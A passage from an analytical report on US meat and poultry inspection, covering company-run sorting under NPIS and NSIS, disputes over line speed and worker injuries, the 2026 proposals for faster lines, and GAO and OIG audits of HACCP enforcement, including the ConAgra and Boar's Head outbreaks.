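The pilot became the model for the two permanent systems, NPIS for poultry (2014) and NSIS for pigs (2019). Plants can choose whether to join, and most large chicken plants have. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026), a proposal to let lines run faster, reports that 148 of the country's 257 chicken plants were under NPIS in 2024 and slaughtered 94 percent of the chickens. Only 22 of 110 turkey plants had joined, but they slaughtered 79 percent of the turkeys.

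Once companies were doing the sorting, the dispute shifted to line speed, which determines how long the remaining government inspectors have to look at each animal and can affect how fast the company's employees have to work.

### What the two systems kept and dropped

An NPIS plant works much like a chicken plant in the redesigned pilot. Company employees sort the birds, one government inspector looks at each bird just before the chiller, and another works away from the line, checking samples and the plant's controls. Traditional chicken lines have up to four inspectors. An NSIS plant has at most three government inspectors on the line, compared with seven in a similar traditional plant.

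All plants, including traditional ones, must have written procedures for keeping faeces and gut bacteria off the meat, and must test for microbes. Chicken plants sample birds before and after chilling, and FSIS sets a minimum frequency. But the company designs much of its programme, including the criteria for deciding when it has lost control of the process. The 1996 rule gave companies less freedom because it set numerical cut-offs for *E. coli*.

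NPIS kept the pilot's two safety limits for chickens but dropped the five on quality defects such as bruises and feathers. In their place, FSIS required plants to keep records showing that their birds met the definition of ready-to-cook poultry. It also left the training of sorters to the companies.

### A third of a second per bird

The fastest traditional chicken lines run at 140 birds a minute with four inspectors, who each examine 35 birds a minute and have about 1.7 seconds per bird. NPIS allows the same speed with one inspector on the line, who has 0.43 seconds per bird. At 175 birds a minute, which some plants already reach, the time falls to 0.34 seconds. In eight hours at that speed, the inspector would look at 84,000 birds, five times as many as an inspector on the traditional line.

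On pig lines, each inspector checks different parts of the animal, so the table gives the combined time of all the inspectors on the line.

| Line | Speed | Inspectors on the line | Combined inspection time per animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens, fastest traditional system | 140 a minute | 4 | 1.7 seconds |
| Chickens, NPIS | 140 a minute | 1 | 0.43 seconds |
| Chickens, NPIS with a waiver | 175 a minute | 1 | 0.34 seconds |
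| Pigs, traditional | 1,106 an hour | 7 | 22.8 seconds |
| Pigs, NSIS | 1,106 an hour | 3 | 9.8 seconds |
| Pigs, NSIS at the highest trial speed | 1,450 an hour | 3 | 7.4 seconds |

The drop for pigs partly reflects work that government inspectors in NSIS plants no longer do, such as cutting and feeling lymph nodes.

An inspector has an average of 0.34 seconds to decide whether each chicken is fit to eat, though a bird may be in view for longer because the inspector can see it approaching. The inspector is supposed to notice both faeces and signs of infection. FSIS argues that a quick look is enough because employees have already sorted, washed and trimmed the birds. It also says that inspectors in the pilot worked effectively at up to 175 birds a minute, but those inspectors may have caught only about one in 90 of the birds with faeces on them.

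USDA's main answer is that checks away from the line matter more. When FSIS created NPIS, it called these checks "more effective in ensuring food safety" and said the new system would free inspectors to do more of them. This is plausible, since an inspector away from the line has time to investigate how a bird became dirty.

These checks cover very few birds, however. An inspector who examines ten birds eight times a shift, as in the pilot, checks 80 of the 84,000. If 800 birds per million have visible faeces, the ceiling FSIS gave for the pilot plants, about 67 dirty birds pass in a shift, and the inspector has about a 6 percent chance of finding even one (1 − 0.9992⁸⁰). Over 40 shifts, the inspector could expect to find two or three. Sampling at this rate might reveal that a plant had become much dirtier, but it removes almost none of the dirty birds. NPIS therefore depends on company sorters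 to catch them.

### The 140-bird limit and its exceptions

USDA's first version of NPIS, proposed in January 2012, would have let every chicken plant run at 175 birds a minute. The final rule kept the limit at 140. FSIS said it first wanted to see whether more plants could keep control of their process as they converted. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, attributed the change to pressure from Congress, advocacy groups and the public. But the group's *New federal poultry rule leaves processing lines unchanged in partial victory* (2014) warned that giving most inspection to company employees made tainted chicken more likely. The National Chicken Council, the industry's trade association, complained that "politics have trumped sound science".

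The 20 chicken plants from the pilot received waivers to continue at up to 175 birds per minute. In 2017 the National Chicken Council asked FSIS to let other NPIS plants run at any speed at which they could maintain process control. The agency rejected the petition in January 2018 but offered more plants the chance to run at 175.

FSIS published the conditions for a waiver that September. A plant needed a year under NPIS, a *Salmonella* rate no higher than the agency's performance standard, and 120 days without a public health alert or related enforcement action. It also had to show that its new equipment or methods would maintain or improve food safety. Once it had the waiver, it had to test for *Salmonella* at least weekly and share the results with FSIS. Two of the 20 pilot plants failed to meet the new conditions.

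FSIS stopped accepting applications for line speed waivers in March 2020, saying it would soon have enough data for a new rule. The Trump administration proposed faster lines for all poultry plants, but the Biden administration quickly withdrew the proposal, as Insurance Journal (2021) reported. The existing waivers remained, and in 2024 the 44 plants that held them slaughtered a third of the country's chickens.

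### Contamination on faster lines

FSIS's main evidence that speed does not make chicken more dangerous is a peer-reviewed 2021 study that it commissioned from L.A. Cox. Cox analysed data from all 97 chicken plants that operated under NPIS between July 2018 and July 2019. Plants with waivers did not have significantly more *Salmonella* than the slower plants, or significantly more noncompliance records related to food safety and process control.

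But plants could get a waiver only if they had good *Salmonella* results and a clean recent record. Even if speed did some harm, these plants could have looked no worse than the others because they had started out better. Companies also chose their own speeds, partly based on what their equipment and staff could handle, and several of the faster plants ran at only 140 to 160. The study is reasonable evidence that well-run plants can go somewhat faster without an obvious loss of safety, but it cannot show what would happen if a plant with a poor record ran at 175.

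This limitation matters because FSIS now wants to drop the conditions. The agency says the plants with waivers are representative of those most likely to speed up, because both groups are large and produce similar volumes. But only the plants with waivers had to pass a test of their safety records.

Cox compared faster and slower plants that had all adopted NPIS, so the study does not show whether NPIS itself made chicken cleaner. In 2014 FSIS promised to assess the new system's effects after it had been widely used for at least a year, based on its own tests for *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter* among other evidence. But when it argued for faster lines in 2026, it cited no study comparing contamination between plants that had converted and plants that had not.

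Such a comparison would be difficult now. The average NPIS plant slaughtered about 60 million chickens in 2024, compared with about 5 million at the average plant outside the system. Any difference in contamination could come from the plants' size, equipment or suppliers. FSIS could have made a better comparison while large plants were converting at different times, by measuring each plant before and after it converted and comparing it with plants still waiting to convert.

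USDA Office of Inspector General's *Food Safety and Inspection Service's Oversight of the New Poultry Inspection System* (2018) examined how FSIS managed the change. It reviewed the national office's policies and procedures and led to two recommendations, which USDA closed in March 2019. USDA Office of Inspector General's *Final Action Verification* (2024) later found that FSIS had supplied enough documentation to justify closing them, but neither review was designed to determine whether the chicken was safer.

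### Injury data for 29 pig plants

For pigs, USDA went further and removed the speed limit for NSIS plants. The 2019 rule let them exceed 1,106 pigs an hour as long as they maintained process control and prevented contamination. USDA forecast that the rule would reduce *Salmonella* illnesses. But according to Food Safety Magazine's *Pork Industry Workers Sue USDA Over New Swine Rule's Faster Line Speeds*, USDA acknowledged in the final rule that the risk model behind this forecast left out the relationship between line speed and *Salmonella*, though it said it had considered the experience of the pilot plants.

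The successful challenge to the rule was about workers. In its 2018 proposal, FSIS wrote that evaluating line speed should include evaluating its effects on employees, and it asked for comments on those effects. It also reported that the five pilot plants had lower average injury rates than 24 traditional plants. Sixteen members of Congress asked the Inspector General to investigate this comparison.

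The USDA Office of Inspector General's *FSIS Rulemaking Process for the Proposed Rule* (2020) found that only one of the 29 plants had injury data for all ten years of the study period. Three of the pilot plants had data for five years, and three of the traditional plants had data for only one. FSIS did not disclose these gaps or mention that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which collected the data, had warned on its website against drawing general conclusions from the data. FSIS did disclose that companies had supplied the figures voluntarily and that factors other than speed could affect injuries.

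FSIS complained that the Inspector General was exaggerating minor errors, such as a wrong date and a missing web address. That complaint is partly fair, since the report did spend time on both, but the missing years were a more serious problem. FSIS also said the injury analysis had never been a basis for the rule. This defence helped it little in court, where it had to explain why it had asked about workers' safety at all.

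### UFCW v. USDA

The United Food and Commercial Workers union (UFCW), which represents slaughterhouse employees, sued over the pig rule in 2019. According to Public Citizen, whose lawyers worked on the case, the court held in April 2020 that the workers could challenge the removal of the speed limit but not the reduction in government inspectors. The case therefore could not settle whether fewer inspectors made pork less safe.

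In *United Food and Commercial Workers Union, Local No. 663* (2021), Judge Joan Ericksen of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota had to decide whether the workers faced a real risk of injury. USDA argued that faster lines need not mean faster work, because plants might hire more people or rearrange the work. Ericksen replied that USDA had not shown how such changes would prevent the injuries workers described. USDA had also justified the rule by predicting $66.93 million a year in benefits from faster production. Ericksen concluded that companies would predictably use the freedom the rule gave them.

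The workers succeeded where consumers had failed in the earlier poultry case because they could explain how the change affected them. Some had worked at both speeds, and government and academic research supported their testimony.

On the merits, USDA said FSIS had no authority to regulate workers' safety. Ericksen found that this lack of authority did not explain why the agency had refused even to consider their safety. USDA's lawyers had concluded in a 2013 memorandum that FSIS could not impose rules solely to protect workers but could take their safety into account. FSIS had done so in 2014, when concern for workers was one reason it kept the line speed limit for chickens. For the pig rule, it had asked the public about injuries and then dismissed the answers as outside its authority. Federal law requires an agency to give a reasoned explanation for its decisions, and Ericksen held that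 FSIS had not given one.

The judge struck down only the part of NSIS that removed the speed limit, and gave plants 90 days to adjust. The ruling was costly for companies that had rebuilt their plants to run faster. Clemens Food Group had spent about $63 million on upgrades and expected an extra $42 million a year in profit. Its lines were averaging 1,250 pigs an hour in mid-2020.

### What the PULSE studies measured

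The limit of 1,106 pigs an hour returned on June 30, 2021. That November, FSIS and OSHA announced a trial in which NSIS plants could run faster while experimenting with staffing, automation and job design. Six plants joined in 2022, with approved speeds of 1,206 to 1,450 pigs an hour. In 2024 they slaughtered about 19 percent of the country's market hogs. The first injury data were too weak to show how speed affected workers, so FSIS changed the trial's terms in February 2024 and had contractors collect better measurements.

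UFCW had also sued over the chicken waivers. In response, FSIS required plants with waivers to supply monthly safety data and take part in a similar study. It published the pig study on January 9, 2025, and the chicken study a day later. The chicken study is known as PULSE (the Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation), a name often used for the pig study too.

Researchers in the pig study enrolled 574 workers at the six plants. They measured how forcefully and how often workers had to move in each job, asked about pain, and tested the air. At the chicken plants, researchers interviewed and surveyed workers and measured the physical demands of their jobs. Forty percent of the chicken workers reported pain caused by their work, but such pain was no more common at plants with faster lines. The risk of injury to muscles and joints depended more on "piece rate", the number of chicken parts each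 worker handled per minute, than on line speed.

Piece rates were similar at fast and slow plants. The faster plants had assigned more people to each job, slowed some of the work done after the birds left the main line, or both. If ten workers split 140 birds a minute equally, each has a piece rate of 14 birds a minute. At 175 birds a minute, the same ten workers would each have to handle 17.5, and the company would need at least 13 workers to keep the piece rate from rising.

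The study therefore supports USDA's claim that a faster line does not have to injure more workers. But preventing the extra injuries depends on employers adding staff, which FSIS says it has no power to require. The plants also took part as a condition of their waivers, so they had a strong reason to staff their lines well while researchers were there. A plant with a permanent right to run faster would not have that incentive.

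The result for pigs seems less clear-cut. Northern Ag Network's *FSIS Extends Waivers to Allow Faster Pork & Poultry Line Speeds* reports that the National Pork Producers Council summarised it as showing that line speed was not the leading factor in the risk of such injuries. Line speed could still contribute to that risk.

### The two proposals of February 2026

On February 19, 2026, FSIS proposed to make the faster speeds permanent. All NPIS chicken plants could run at 175 birds a minute, and turkey plants could go from 55 to 60. FSIS based the turkey figure mainly on the one plant that already had a waiver, and acknowledged that its data were limited. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026) would again remove the limit for pigs. Both proposals would also stop requiring plants to certify each year that they monitor work-related conditions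 among their employees.

Chicken plants would no longer need a good *Salmonella* record or a year's experience with NPIS to run at 175 birds per minute. They would not have to share weekly *Salmonella* results with FSIS either, although they would have to reassess their HACCP plans before speeding up. FSIS argues the conditions have served their purpose, because plants have shown they can maintain process control at higher speeds. If a plant fails to maintain control, the inspector in charge can slow the line.

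This safeguard depends on what "process control" means. A footnote in the pig proposal defines it as a plant's food safety system "performing as intended to consistently control hazards", though the Consumer Federation of America considers the term undefined. The company designs that system and chooses many of the criteria for judging it. The government does set a *Salmonella* performance standard for chicken plants, currently 9.8 percent of carcasses positive, but it has none for whole pig carcasses. FSIS says an inspector would slow a chicken line after "recurring" positive tests or repeated enforcement actions, but does not say how many. An inspector enforcing a limit of 1,106 pigs an hour only has to count them, but one who thinks a plant has lost process control has to defend that judgement to the company and perhaps to a supervisor.

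Industry's case is largely economic. The National Chicken Council's *NCC Submits Comments Supporting USDA Proposal to Increase Chicken Line Speeds* (2026) argued that the 140-bird limit puts American companies at a disadvantage to those in the EU, Britain and Canada, which it said have no mandatory limits. According to FSIS, the Netherlands has a limit, but other EU countries let official veterinarians judge what speed a plant can manage. FSIS asked whether the United States should follow the EU approach and drop the limit for chickens. The president of the pork producers' council said in 2025 that losing the faster lines could cost some farmers nearly $10 a pig.

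The chicken industry also expects faster lines to create jobs and improve farmers' cash flow. The gain in cash flow may be small for farmers as a group, since FSIS assumes that demand for chicken, not line speed, determines how many birds companies slaughter. The National Chicken Council (2026) pointed to a steady fall in contamination at the pilot plants, even though they ran at 175 birds per minute. That suggests plants can run fast and still produce cleaner birds, but the pilot plants had volunteered and had changed much besides their speed.

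USDA (2026) promised lower food costs for families. FSIS's central estimates of net benefits are $184 million a year for the chicken proposal and about $253 million for the pig proposal. Patti Truant Anderson of Johns Hopkins University opposed both proposals in *Comment Letters on the USDA Food Safety and Inspection Service's proposal* (2026). Anderson objected that they would endanger workers whose jobs were already harsh and dangerous, and also raised concerns about food safety and the environment.

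FSIS has prepared for another lawsuit over workers' safety. It argues that the Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) undermined Ericksen's ruling. The Court held that an agency need not study the environmental effects of projects it has no power to regulate. A judge might not extend that decision to a rule about slaughter lines, because it concerned a specific environmental law. FSIS also argues that PULSE found no link between line speed and injuries, so it has at least addressed the evidence this time, even if its legal argument fails.

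The public comment period closed on April 20, 2026. Bloomberg Government still described the changes as proposals on May 29, and it is unclear whether USDA has finalized either since. The existing waivers for chicken and pig plants remain in force until the rulemaking ends.

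## Audits of meat and poultry enforcement

To keep faster lines safe, FSIS relies on inspectors to step in when a plant loses control of its process. Since 1999, auditors have examined whether inspectors do so and whether the agency supports them when they do. Most of the audits came from GAO and USDA's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG).

Both audits found serious weaknesses. Companies wrote poor plans, inspectors were unable to judge them, and FSIS often took no serious action over violations its inspectors had recorded. Critics have cited the audits as proof that HACCP does not work, but abolishing it would not have fixed all three problems.

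### Plans that left out hazards

In 1999 GAO visited 32 of the roughly 2,600 plants that had adopted HACCP and looked at 57 plans. All 57 plans followed the seven principles, but companies let GAO study only 28 of them in detail. In 13 of those, the company had dismissed a hazard as unlikely because it controlled the hazard through "good manufacturing practices", meaning its own general routines. USDA had banned this reasoning in January 1998 because inspectors could verify only the controls in the HACCP plan, but it had ordered a reassessment of only one of the 13 plans.

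One manager told GAO that his plant had moved several critical control points out of its HACCP plan because inspectors were finding too many violations. A poultry plant that moved its chiller out of the plan could keep checking the temperature every hour, but a missed reading would no longer count as a HACCP violation.

USDA OIG's *Implementation of the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point System* (2000) reports on visits to 15 plants in eight states, chosen to include both problem plants and plants with satisfactory records. Auditors reviewed 57 of the plants' 107 HACCP plans and found at least one incomplete plan at 14 of the 15 plants. Because the plants were hand-picked, the results don't establish how common incomplete plans were nationally, but they can hardly have been rare. One plant had eight plans with no critical control points because it had judged that no hazard was likely.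 The same plant had failed the government's *Salmonella* standard twice before passing.

FSIS's model plan for fully cooked products had seven critical control points, while the plans at most plants making such products had one or two. Companies that had used HACCP before it was mandatory generally cut control points once the rule took effect, often to one per plan. Inspectors and district officials believed that companies kept their plans short to limit what the government could check.

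In the companies' defence, the advisory committee behind the seven principles had said that HACCP should rest on other programmes, such as quality control, which companies often manage separately. The auditors also found that most plants used more controls than their plans listed, that the controls generally seemed adequate, and that no plant was flagrantly unhygienic. The short plans therefore reduced government oversight without necessarily making food less safe.

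HACCP plans also affected which test results inspectors saw. FSIS told the auditors that companies had to share results only if the tests were in the HACCP plan or had identified an adulterated product. At one plant, the company's tests found signs of *Listeria monocytogenes*, which can cause a fatal infection, in 28 samples from floors, equipment and other surfaces between February and June 1999. Fifteen came from rooms that held ready-to-eat food, but the company did not test the food. The inspector in charge knew nothing about the results until after the audit. The inspector was entitled to see the records because the company had mentioned the testing in its plan, but did not know that.

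The auditors also described a plant outside their sample that found *Listeria* on its hot dog line from July to November 1998, did not tell FSIS, and then stopped testing. People became ill from its products, and some died. The company recalled about 35 million pounds of meat.

FSIS generally agreed with the findings, but OIG accepted the agency's response to only four of the 20 recommendations and wanted details and dates for the rest. FSIS insisted that it had "clear authority" to enforce HACCP. Industry was more defensive. In Just Food's *OIG Report "Not a Safety Indicator" for Nation's Meat and Poultry Supply*, Jenny Scott of the National Food Processors Association said the report did not justify a return to "command and control" inspection.

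### Inspectors who did not know their powers

Many FSIS inspectors were unsure what authority the agency had, though that authority may have been clear. GAO telephoned 161 inspectors chosen at random from those trained to work in small plants. Sixty-five percent rated their overall preparation as good or excellent. GAO then asked three factual questions and compared the replies with answers from FSIS's technical centre.

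| Question | FSIS's answer | Inspectors who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| Can you ask for changes to a HACCP plan during a basic compliance check? | No | 61% |
| How often should you collect *Salmonella* samples once told to begin? | Every day the plant makes the product | 65% |
| Can you act on contamination found by company tests outside the HACCP plan? | Yes | 32% |

Only 13 percent answered all three questions correctly. That is about the share expected if inspectors who knew one answer were no more likely to know the others (0.61 × 0.65 × 0.32 = 0.127), so the confusion was probably not limited to a badly trained minority. The third question mattered most, because inspectors at a Colorado beef plant later made the same mistake.

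FSIS's answer to the first question also shows that an inspector who thought a plan was defective could not ask the company to change it. Training reflected this limited role, with only one of 12 modules covering the science behind HACCP.

GAO also asked whether inspectors had learned to record a violation immediately or to let the company's system work first. Two-thirds said they had learned to let the system work first, and a quarter said they had learned to record the violation immediately. FSIS's technical centre said there was no definitive answer. The inspectors' answers, which came from a random sample, independently support what inspectors had told Nestor and Hauter, that they were instructed to "let the system work".

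Companies complained that inspectors wrote inaccurate noncompliance records. Between June 1998 and September 1999, 234 plants filed 1,564 appeals. FSIS decided 1,500 of them and granted 449, or 30 percent. GAO could not tell whether inspectors had made many mistakes or supervisors had given in to companies, because FSIS's database was missing many of the explanations and some of the appeals. Some managers said they appealed because nobody had told them how many records it would take to shut down their plant.

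USDA called GAO's report accurate and balanced. GAO had recommended that FSIS review every HACCP plan, and GAO later listed this recommendation as implemented.

### Repeat violations and suspensions on hold

GAO's 2002 audit drew on much more evidence, including FSIS's own reviews. In 2000 and 2001, FSIS had sent expert teams to 47 plants with potentially serious problems, and the teams found significant violations in the HACCP plans at 44. Fifteen of the 47 plants had left the bacterium that prompted the review off their lists of likely hazards. One plant named USDA's inspection as its control for a hazard in incoming animals.

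These were known problem plants, so 44 out of 47 is not a typical rate. More worrying, inspectors at ten of the plants where the teams found serious problems had not recorded a single HACCP violation in the previous 12 months. Nationwide, GAO found that inspectors had recorded no HACCP violations in 2001 at 2,776 of 5,057 plants, or 55 percent. Some of these plants must have been well run, and many were very small and had been under HACCP for only a year or so. But the number surprised FSIS officials, and one said that inspectors who recorded no violations might not understand their duties. In three districts, FSIS's reviewers found that inspectors had failed to record basic defects in HACCP plans at about 91 percent of the plants sampled.

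FSIS had never expected ordinary inspectors to judge the science in the plans. It had created a new post, the consumer safety officer, to do that, but by May 2002 it had 32 of the 500 or so officers it might need, partly because Congress had not approved the money to hire them in 2000. In one district, these officers had reviewed 59 plants, starting with those that showed signs of trouble. FSIS then suspended three, threatened 17 with enforcement and told 24 to reassess their plans. This suggests that FSIS was often willing to act on what trained reviewers found.

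FSIS was less willing to act on repeated violations. GAO read 1,180 noncompliance records from 16 beef and poultry plants, all among the worst 4 percent for the share of HACCP checks that found a violation. Inspectors had marked 559 of the records as repeats. This count is unreliable because FSIS had no standard definition of a repeat. Inspectors at one plant linked violations only within the same calendar month, while those at another went back four years.

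The most common repeat violation was visible faeces, which appeared at 11 of the 16 plants. FSIS did not suspend any of the 11 or withhold the mark of inspection. One plant received 154 records for faeces in a year, 109 of them marked as repeats. Another plant had 96. Officials defended their leniency towards it by saying that this number was "not out of line" for a large plant and that most of the spots were no more than a quarter of an inch across. Large plants process far more carcasses, but FSIS's rule allowed no visible faeces, and even a small spot can carry *E. coli* O157:H7.

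Suspensions had little effect either. GAO examined 60 in three districts and found that FSIS had put 57 on hold, 28 on the day it issued them, so those plants lost almost no production. FSIS guidance said a suspension should not normally stay on hold for more than 90 days. Of the 30 cases that FSIS had closed since publishing that limit, only one met it, and the average was 316 days. FSIS replied that its average had since fallen to 105 days, but this figure included sanitation cases and left out open cases.

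At one plant in the Alameda district, in California, FSIS imposed three successive suspensions and put each on hold. District officials recommended withdrawing inspection, but headquarters told them there was insufficient cause. The inspectors had found the violations and their managers wanted to act, so a failure to detect problems does not explain the outcome.

Plants that failed two sets of *Salmonella* tests took an average of 608 days from the first failure to pass a third set. The plants spent part of that time making repairs or changing their HACCP plans, but FSIS took about three months to begin its review and another two and a half to send the plant its findings. The *Supreme Beef* ruling does not excuse these delays, because it did not stop FSIS from testing or reviewing plants sooner.

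USDA found the report's title misleading and suggested replacing "Better USDA Oversight" with "Continued USDA Oversight". Commenting on draft findings, the Consumer Federation of America (2002) said government and industry had "put profit ahead of public health". GAO documented the delays but made no finding about motives.

### The ConAgra recall

In 2002, ground beef from a ConAgra plant in Greeley, Colorado, sickened at least 46 people in 16 states with *E. coli* O157:H7, and the company recalled 18 million pounds of it. Raw ground beef contaminated with this bacterium, unlike beef contaminated with *Salmonella*, was illegal to sell, so FSIS had clear grounds to act.

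According to CIDRAP News' *FSIS, ConAgra share blame for massive 2002 beef recall* (2003), OIG found that evidence of contamination had been available to both ConAgra and FSIS since January 2001. ConAgra's HACCP plan assumed that *E. coli* O157:H7 was unlikely, and carcass tests under the plan found none. But the company also tested beef trimmings outside the plan, and at least 63 of those tests were positive in 2002. Inspectors knew about some of the positive results but did not pursue them because they thought they had no authority to review a company's own tests and could not use results from outside the plan to make ConAgra reassess it. In GAO's survey three years earlier, two-thirds of inspectors had not answered almost the same question correctly.

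Government testing did not fill the gap, because FSIS exempted plants from it if they did their own testing under a HACCP plan. OIG had criticised a similar exemption for ground beef in 2000. FSIS had repeatedly cited ConAgra for faeces on carcasses but accepted what OIG called "superficial stopgap measures", such as retraining an employee. Fox News reported that some inspectors had told their supervisors about the positive tests and the faeces, but that the supervisors did not always respond.

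Garry McKee, who ran FSIS, called ConAgra an isolated case that did not reflect how the agency had enforced HACCP elsewhere. OIG examined the plant because of an outbreak, so that case alone cannot show how common such failures were. But the earlier audits had found the same gaps in plans and the same confusion about authority at other plants. By then, FSIS had ended the testing exemption and ordered beef companies to reassess their plans on the assumption that *E. coli* O157:H7 was likely. OIG made 31 recommendations and accepted FSIS's responses to ten of them. FSIS still did not "want or plan to have approval authority" over HACCP plans.

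Public Citizen's *Inspector General Report Confirms That Meat Inspection Program is Ineffective* (Lovera, 2003) said the audit confirmed that HACCP did not protect consumers. The audit does show that companies could use the boundary of a HACCP plan to keep bad results from having consequences. But FSIS could have removed most of the problem by telling inspectors they were allowed to use those results.

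In another case from the same year, USDA OIG examined Jack Lambersky Poultry Products after a recall connected with a *Listeria* outbreak. Government inspectors had written few noncompliance records there in 2001 and 2002 and had received minimal supervision. The company's own quality control staff had documented repeated deficiencies, so inspectors would have learned more by reading the company's records, contrary to the usual complaint about company paperwork.

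### Pig plants and the ten most cited

OIG's 2013 audit of pig plants produced the numbers that critics quote most often. According to Food Safety News' *Too Many Repeat Violators in Hog Slaughter, IG Report Says*, FSIS issued 44,128 noncompliance records but suspended only 28 of the country's 616 pig slaughter plants. Food Safety News says the records covered three years, but The Pig Site's *Tougher Action Urged against Plants Repeating Violations* (2013) says the auditors reviewed fiscal years 2008 to 2011. Over those four years, the average plant received about 18 records a year.

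Comparing 44,128 records with 28 suspensions exaggerates the problem, since many violations are too minor to justify closing a plant. Individual plants are better evidence. An animal welfare advocate's account of the audit, published in HuffPost, described a South Carolina plant with more than 800 violations, including faeces on a carcass after the final trim, nearly 100 cases of exposed or possibly adulterated products, and cockroaches on the slaughter floor. FSIS never suspended the plant. OIG concluded that FSIS's enforcement policies did not deter plants from repeating violations.

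The auditors also visited 30 plants. According to the summary in beSpacific's *Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2013), inspectors at eight of them did not always examine internal organs as required or did not act on violations. Investigate Midwest (2013) reported that OIG had focused on plants with warning signs, so this rate cannot be applied to all pig plants. The count of eight also combines two faults. Failing to act on a company's violations is poor enforcement, but examining organs was the inspectors' own job under the 1906 act and was unrelated to a company's HACCP plan.

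The finding that most damaged the case for company sorting was that three of the ten plants with the most noncompliance records were in the pilot, according to Meat+Poultry. One of them topped the list, with nearly 50 percent more records than the next plant. This looks damning because only five of the 616 plants were in the pilot. The National Consumers League's *Cheers and jeers for American meat industry* used the finding against the pilot.

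But all five pilot plants were large, and large plants get more records. In GAO's 2002 sample, large plants averaged 110 records a year, small ones 69 and very small ones 12, even though GAO had picked all of them for their high violation rates. A fairer comparison is with the 21 similar traditional pig plants that FSIS used in its 2014 evaluation. If the ten most cited plants all came from these 26, and the pilot plants were no more likely than the others to be among them, three or more pilot plants would still make the list about 27 percent of the time. The assumption that all ten came from this group favors the pilot, because other large plants could have made the list, but the calculation shows that size could explain much of the result.

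Inspectors may also have checked pilot plants more often. No count is available for the pig plants, but inspectors in the chicken pilot did about 1.6 times as many checks away from the line as in comparable plants. If the same was true for pigs, a pilot plant that was no dirtier than the others would have received about 60 percent more records, which is more than the gap between the two most cited plants.

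The number of checks probably does not fully explain the pilot plants' citations, since FSIS also found a somewhat higher rate of health-related violations per check in those plants for 2006 to 2010. The top-ten figure is therefore weak evidence that company sorting made pig plants worse, but better evidence that FSIS was not paying attention, because the most cited pig plant in the country was part of an experiment that the agency had not evaluated in 15 years.

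OIG could have avoided much of this difficulty by comparing noncompliance rates. FSIS's *Quarterly Enforcement Report* gives the overall rate for the plants the agency inspects. From October to December 2024, inspectors performed 1,922,534 checks and wrote 22,338 noncompliance records, or about one record for every 86 checks. But a low rate could mean either that a plant is clean or that its inspector is lenient.

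Food Quality & Safety reported that OIG wanted FSIS to take progressively stronger action against repeat violators, standardise the point at which violations lead to enforcement, and monitor inspectors better. GAO had asked for much the same in 2002.

### Boar's Head

In 2024, *Listeria* in meat from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, made 61 people ill, ten of whom died. Inspectors had recorded many violations there before the outbreak. FSIS later reviewed the plant's records from January 2022 to September 2024, and Meat+Poultry listed some of the inspectors' findings. Before work began, inspectors found meat and fat from the previous day still on equipment. Condensation dripped onto exposed food, and a fan blew it directly onto products. Inspectors also found rust, peeling caulk, and holes and broken flooring that could hold moisture. *Listeria* grows well in cold, wet places, so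 these conditions were warning signs even when nobody had found the bacterium.

The plant kept running while the records accumulated, and it closed only after the outbreak. Most of the inspectors who wrote them worked for the state of Virginia, which inspected the plant on USDA's behalf under a federal-state agreement. This put a second government between the inspectors and FSIS, but the inspectors did notice and record the problems. The more serious failure was that nobody with the power to close the plant treated the recorded problems as a pattern.

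FSIS published its review on January 10, 2025. According to Penn State Food Safety (2025), the review mostly covered how the agency could improve its own sampling, communication and response, and it included both state and federal employees. Agri-Pulse reported that FSIS would test ready-to-eat food and surfaces for a wider range of *Listeria* species, check plants' *Listeria* risks every week, and give inspectors better training and tools to recognise repeated problems. FSIS would also study which warning signs should trigger a review of a plant. LexBlog quoted FSIS as saying any expanded approach to *Listeria* would need more money.

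Auditors had already recommended two of these measures. In 2000 OIG said FSIS needed to know about all positive tests, "generic or otherwise", because harmless *Listeria* species indicate conditions in which the dangerous species can live. In 2002 GAO asked for clear criteria for repeat violations.

OIG opened its own inquiry into FSIS's handling of the plant in October 2024, after Senator Richard Blumenthal asked for one. Henderson (2024), in *Following Deadly Listeria Outbreak, USDA Launches Internal Investigation*, reported that Phyllis Fong, who had also been Inspector General during the ConAgra audit, made the decision.

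### What abolishing HACCP would have changed

The hazards missing from incomplete HACCP plans would still exist without HACCP, and no company would have to analyse them. But HACCP did give companies an incentive to write less. Inspectors checked what was in the plan, so a company could reduce government oversight by leaving something out. FSIS could have weakened this incentive by requiring certain control points or by claiming access to every test result, both of which OIG recommended.

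The inspectors' inability to judge plans also resulted from HACCP, since nobody had needed that skill before. It was not inevitable, though. The consumer safety officers could judge the plans, but there were too few of them.

FSIS would be reluctant to act under any system. Most of the violations at Boar's Head concerned dirt, water and broken floors, which inspectors had looked for long before 1996. FSIS's unannounced reviews of 1993 to 1995 had found chronic offenders under the old rules too. HACCP had no bearing on one of the worst lapses, at the Hallmark slaughterhouse in California in 2007, where workers used electric shocks and a forklift on cattle that could not stand. USDA OIG's *Evaluation of FSIS Management Controls Over Pre-Slaughter Activities* found that inspectors had skipped required checks of live animals, a duty that had always belonged to the government.

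The 1996 reforms may still have made it easier for inspectors to do nothing, because plants no longer needed their approval each morning before starting work. Inspectors at Boar's Head could have barred the use of the dirty equipment, but the plant could start work unless they did.

None of the major audits recommended repealing HACCP. Auditors asked for fuller plans, better-trained inspectors, access to test results and firm deadlines. GAO, in its reviews of the pilot, and OIG, in its audit of NPIS, also asked for better evidence and management. USDA OIG's *HACCP* (2005) found fewer deficiencies at very small plants after FSIS had reviewed their plans, though some plans were still incomplete. But GAO had itself recommended HACCP, and the auditors' task was to judge how well FSIS was running it. They did not compare it with a well-funded version of the old system, so their support for keeping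 HACCP is only weak evidence that it was the better choice.

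## Audits of the seafood programme

Every meat and poultry plant in those audits had a government inspector on site at least once a shift. Seafood companies have worked under HACCP since 1997 with about one inspection a year at best. Their regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most food other than meat and poultry.

The charge that HACCP handed inspection to companies is hard to apply to seafood, because before the rule FDA inspected each seafood plant only about once every four years on average. The seafood audits are more useful as evidence of how a company-run system performs when the government rarely checks it.

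### Plans, visits and importers

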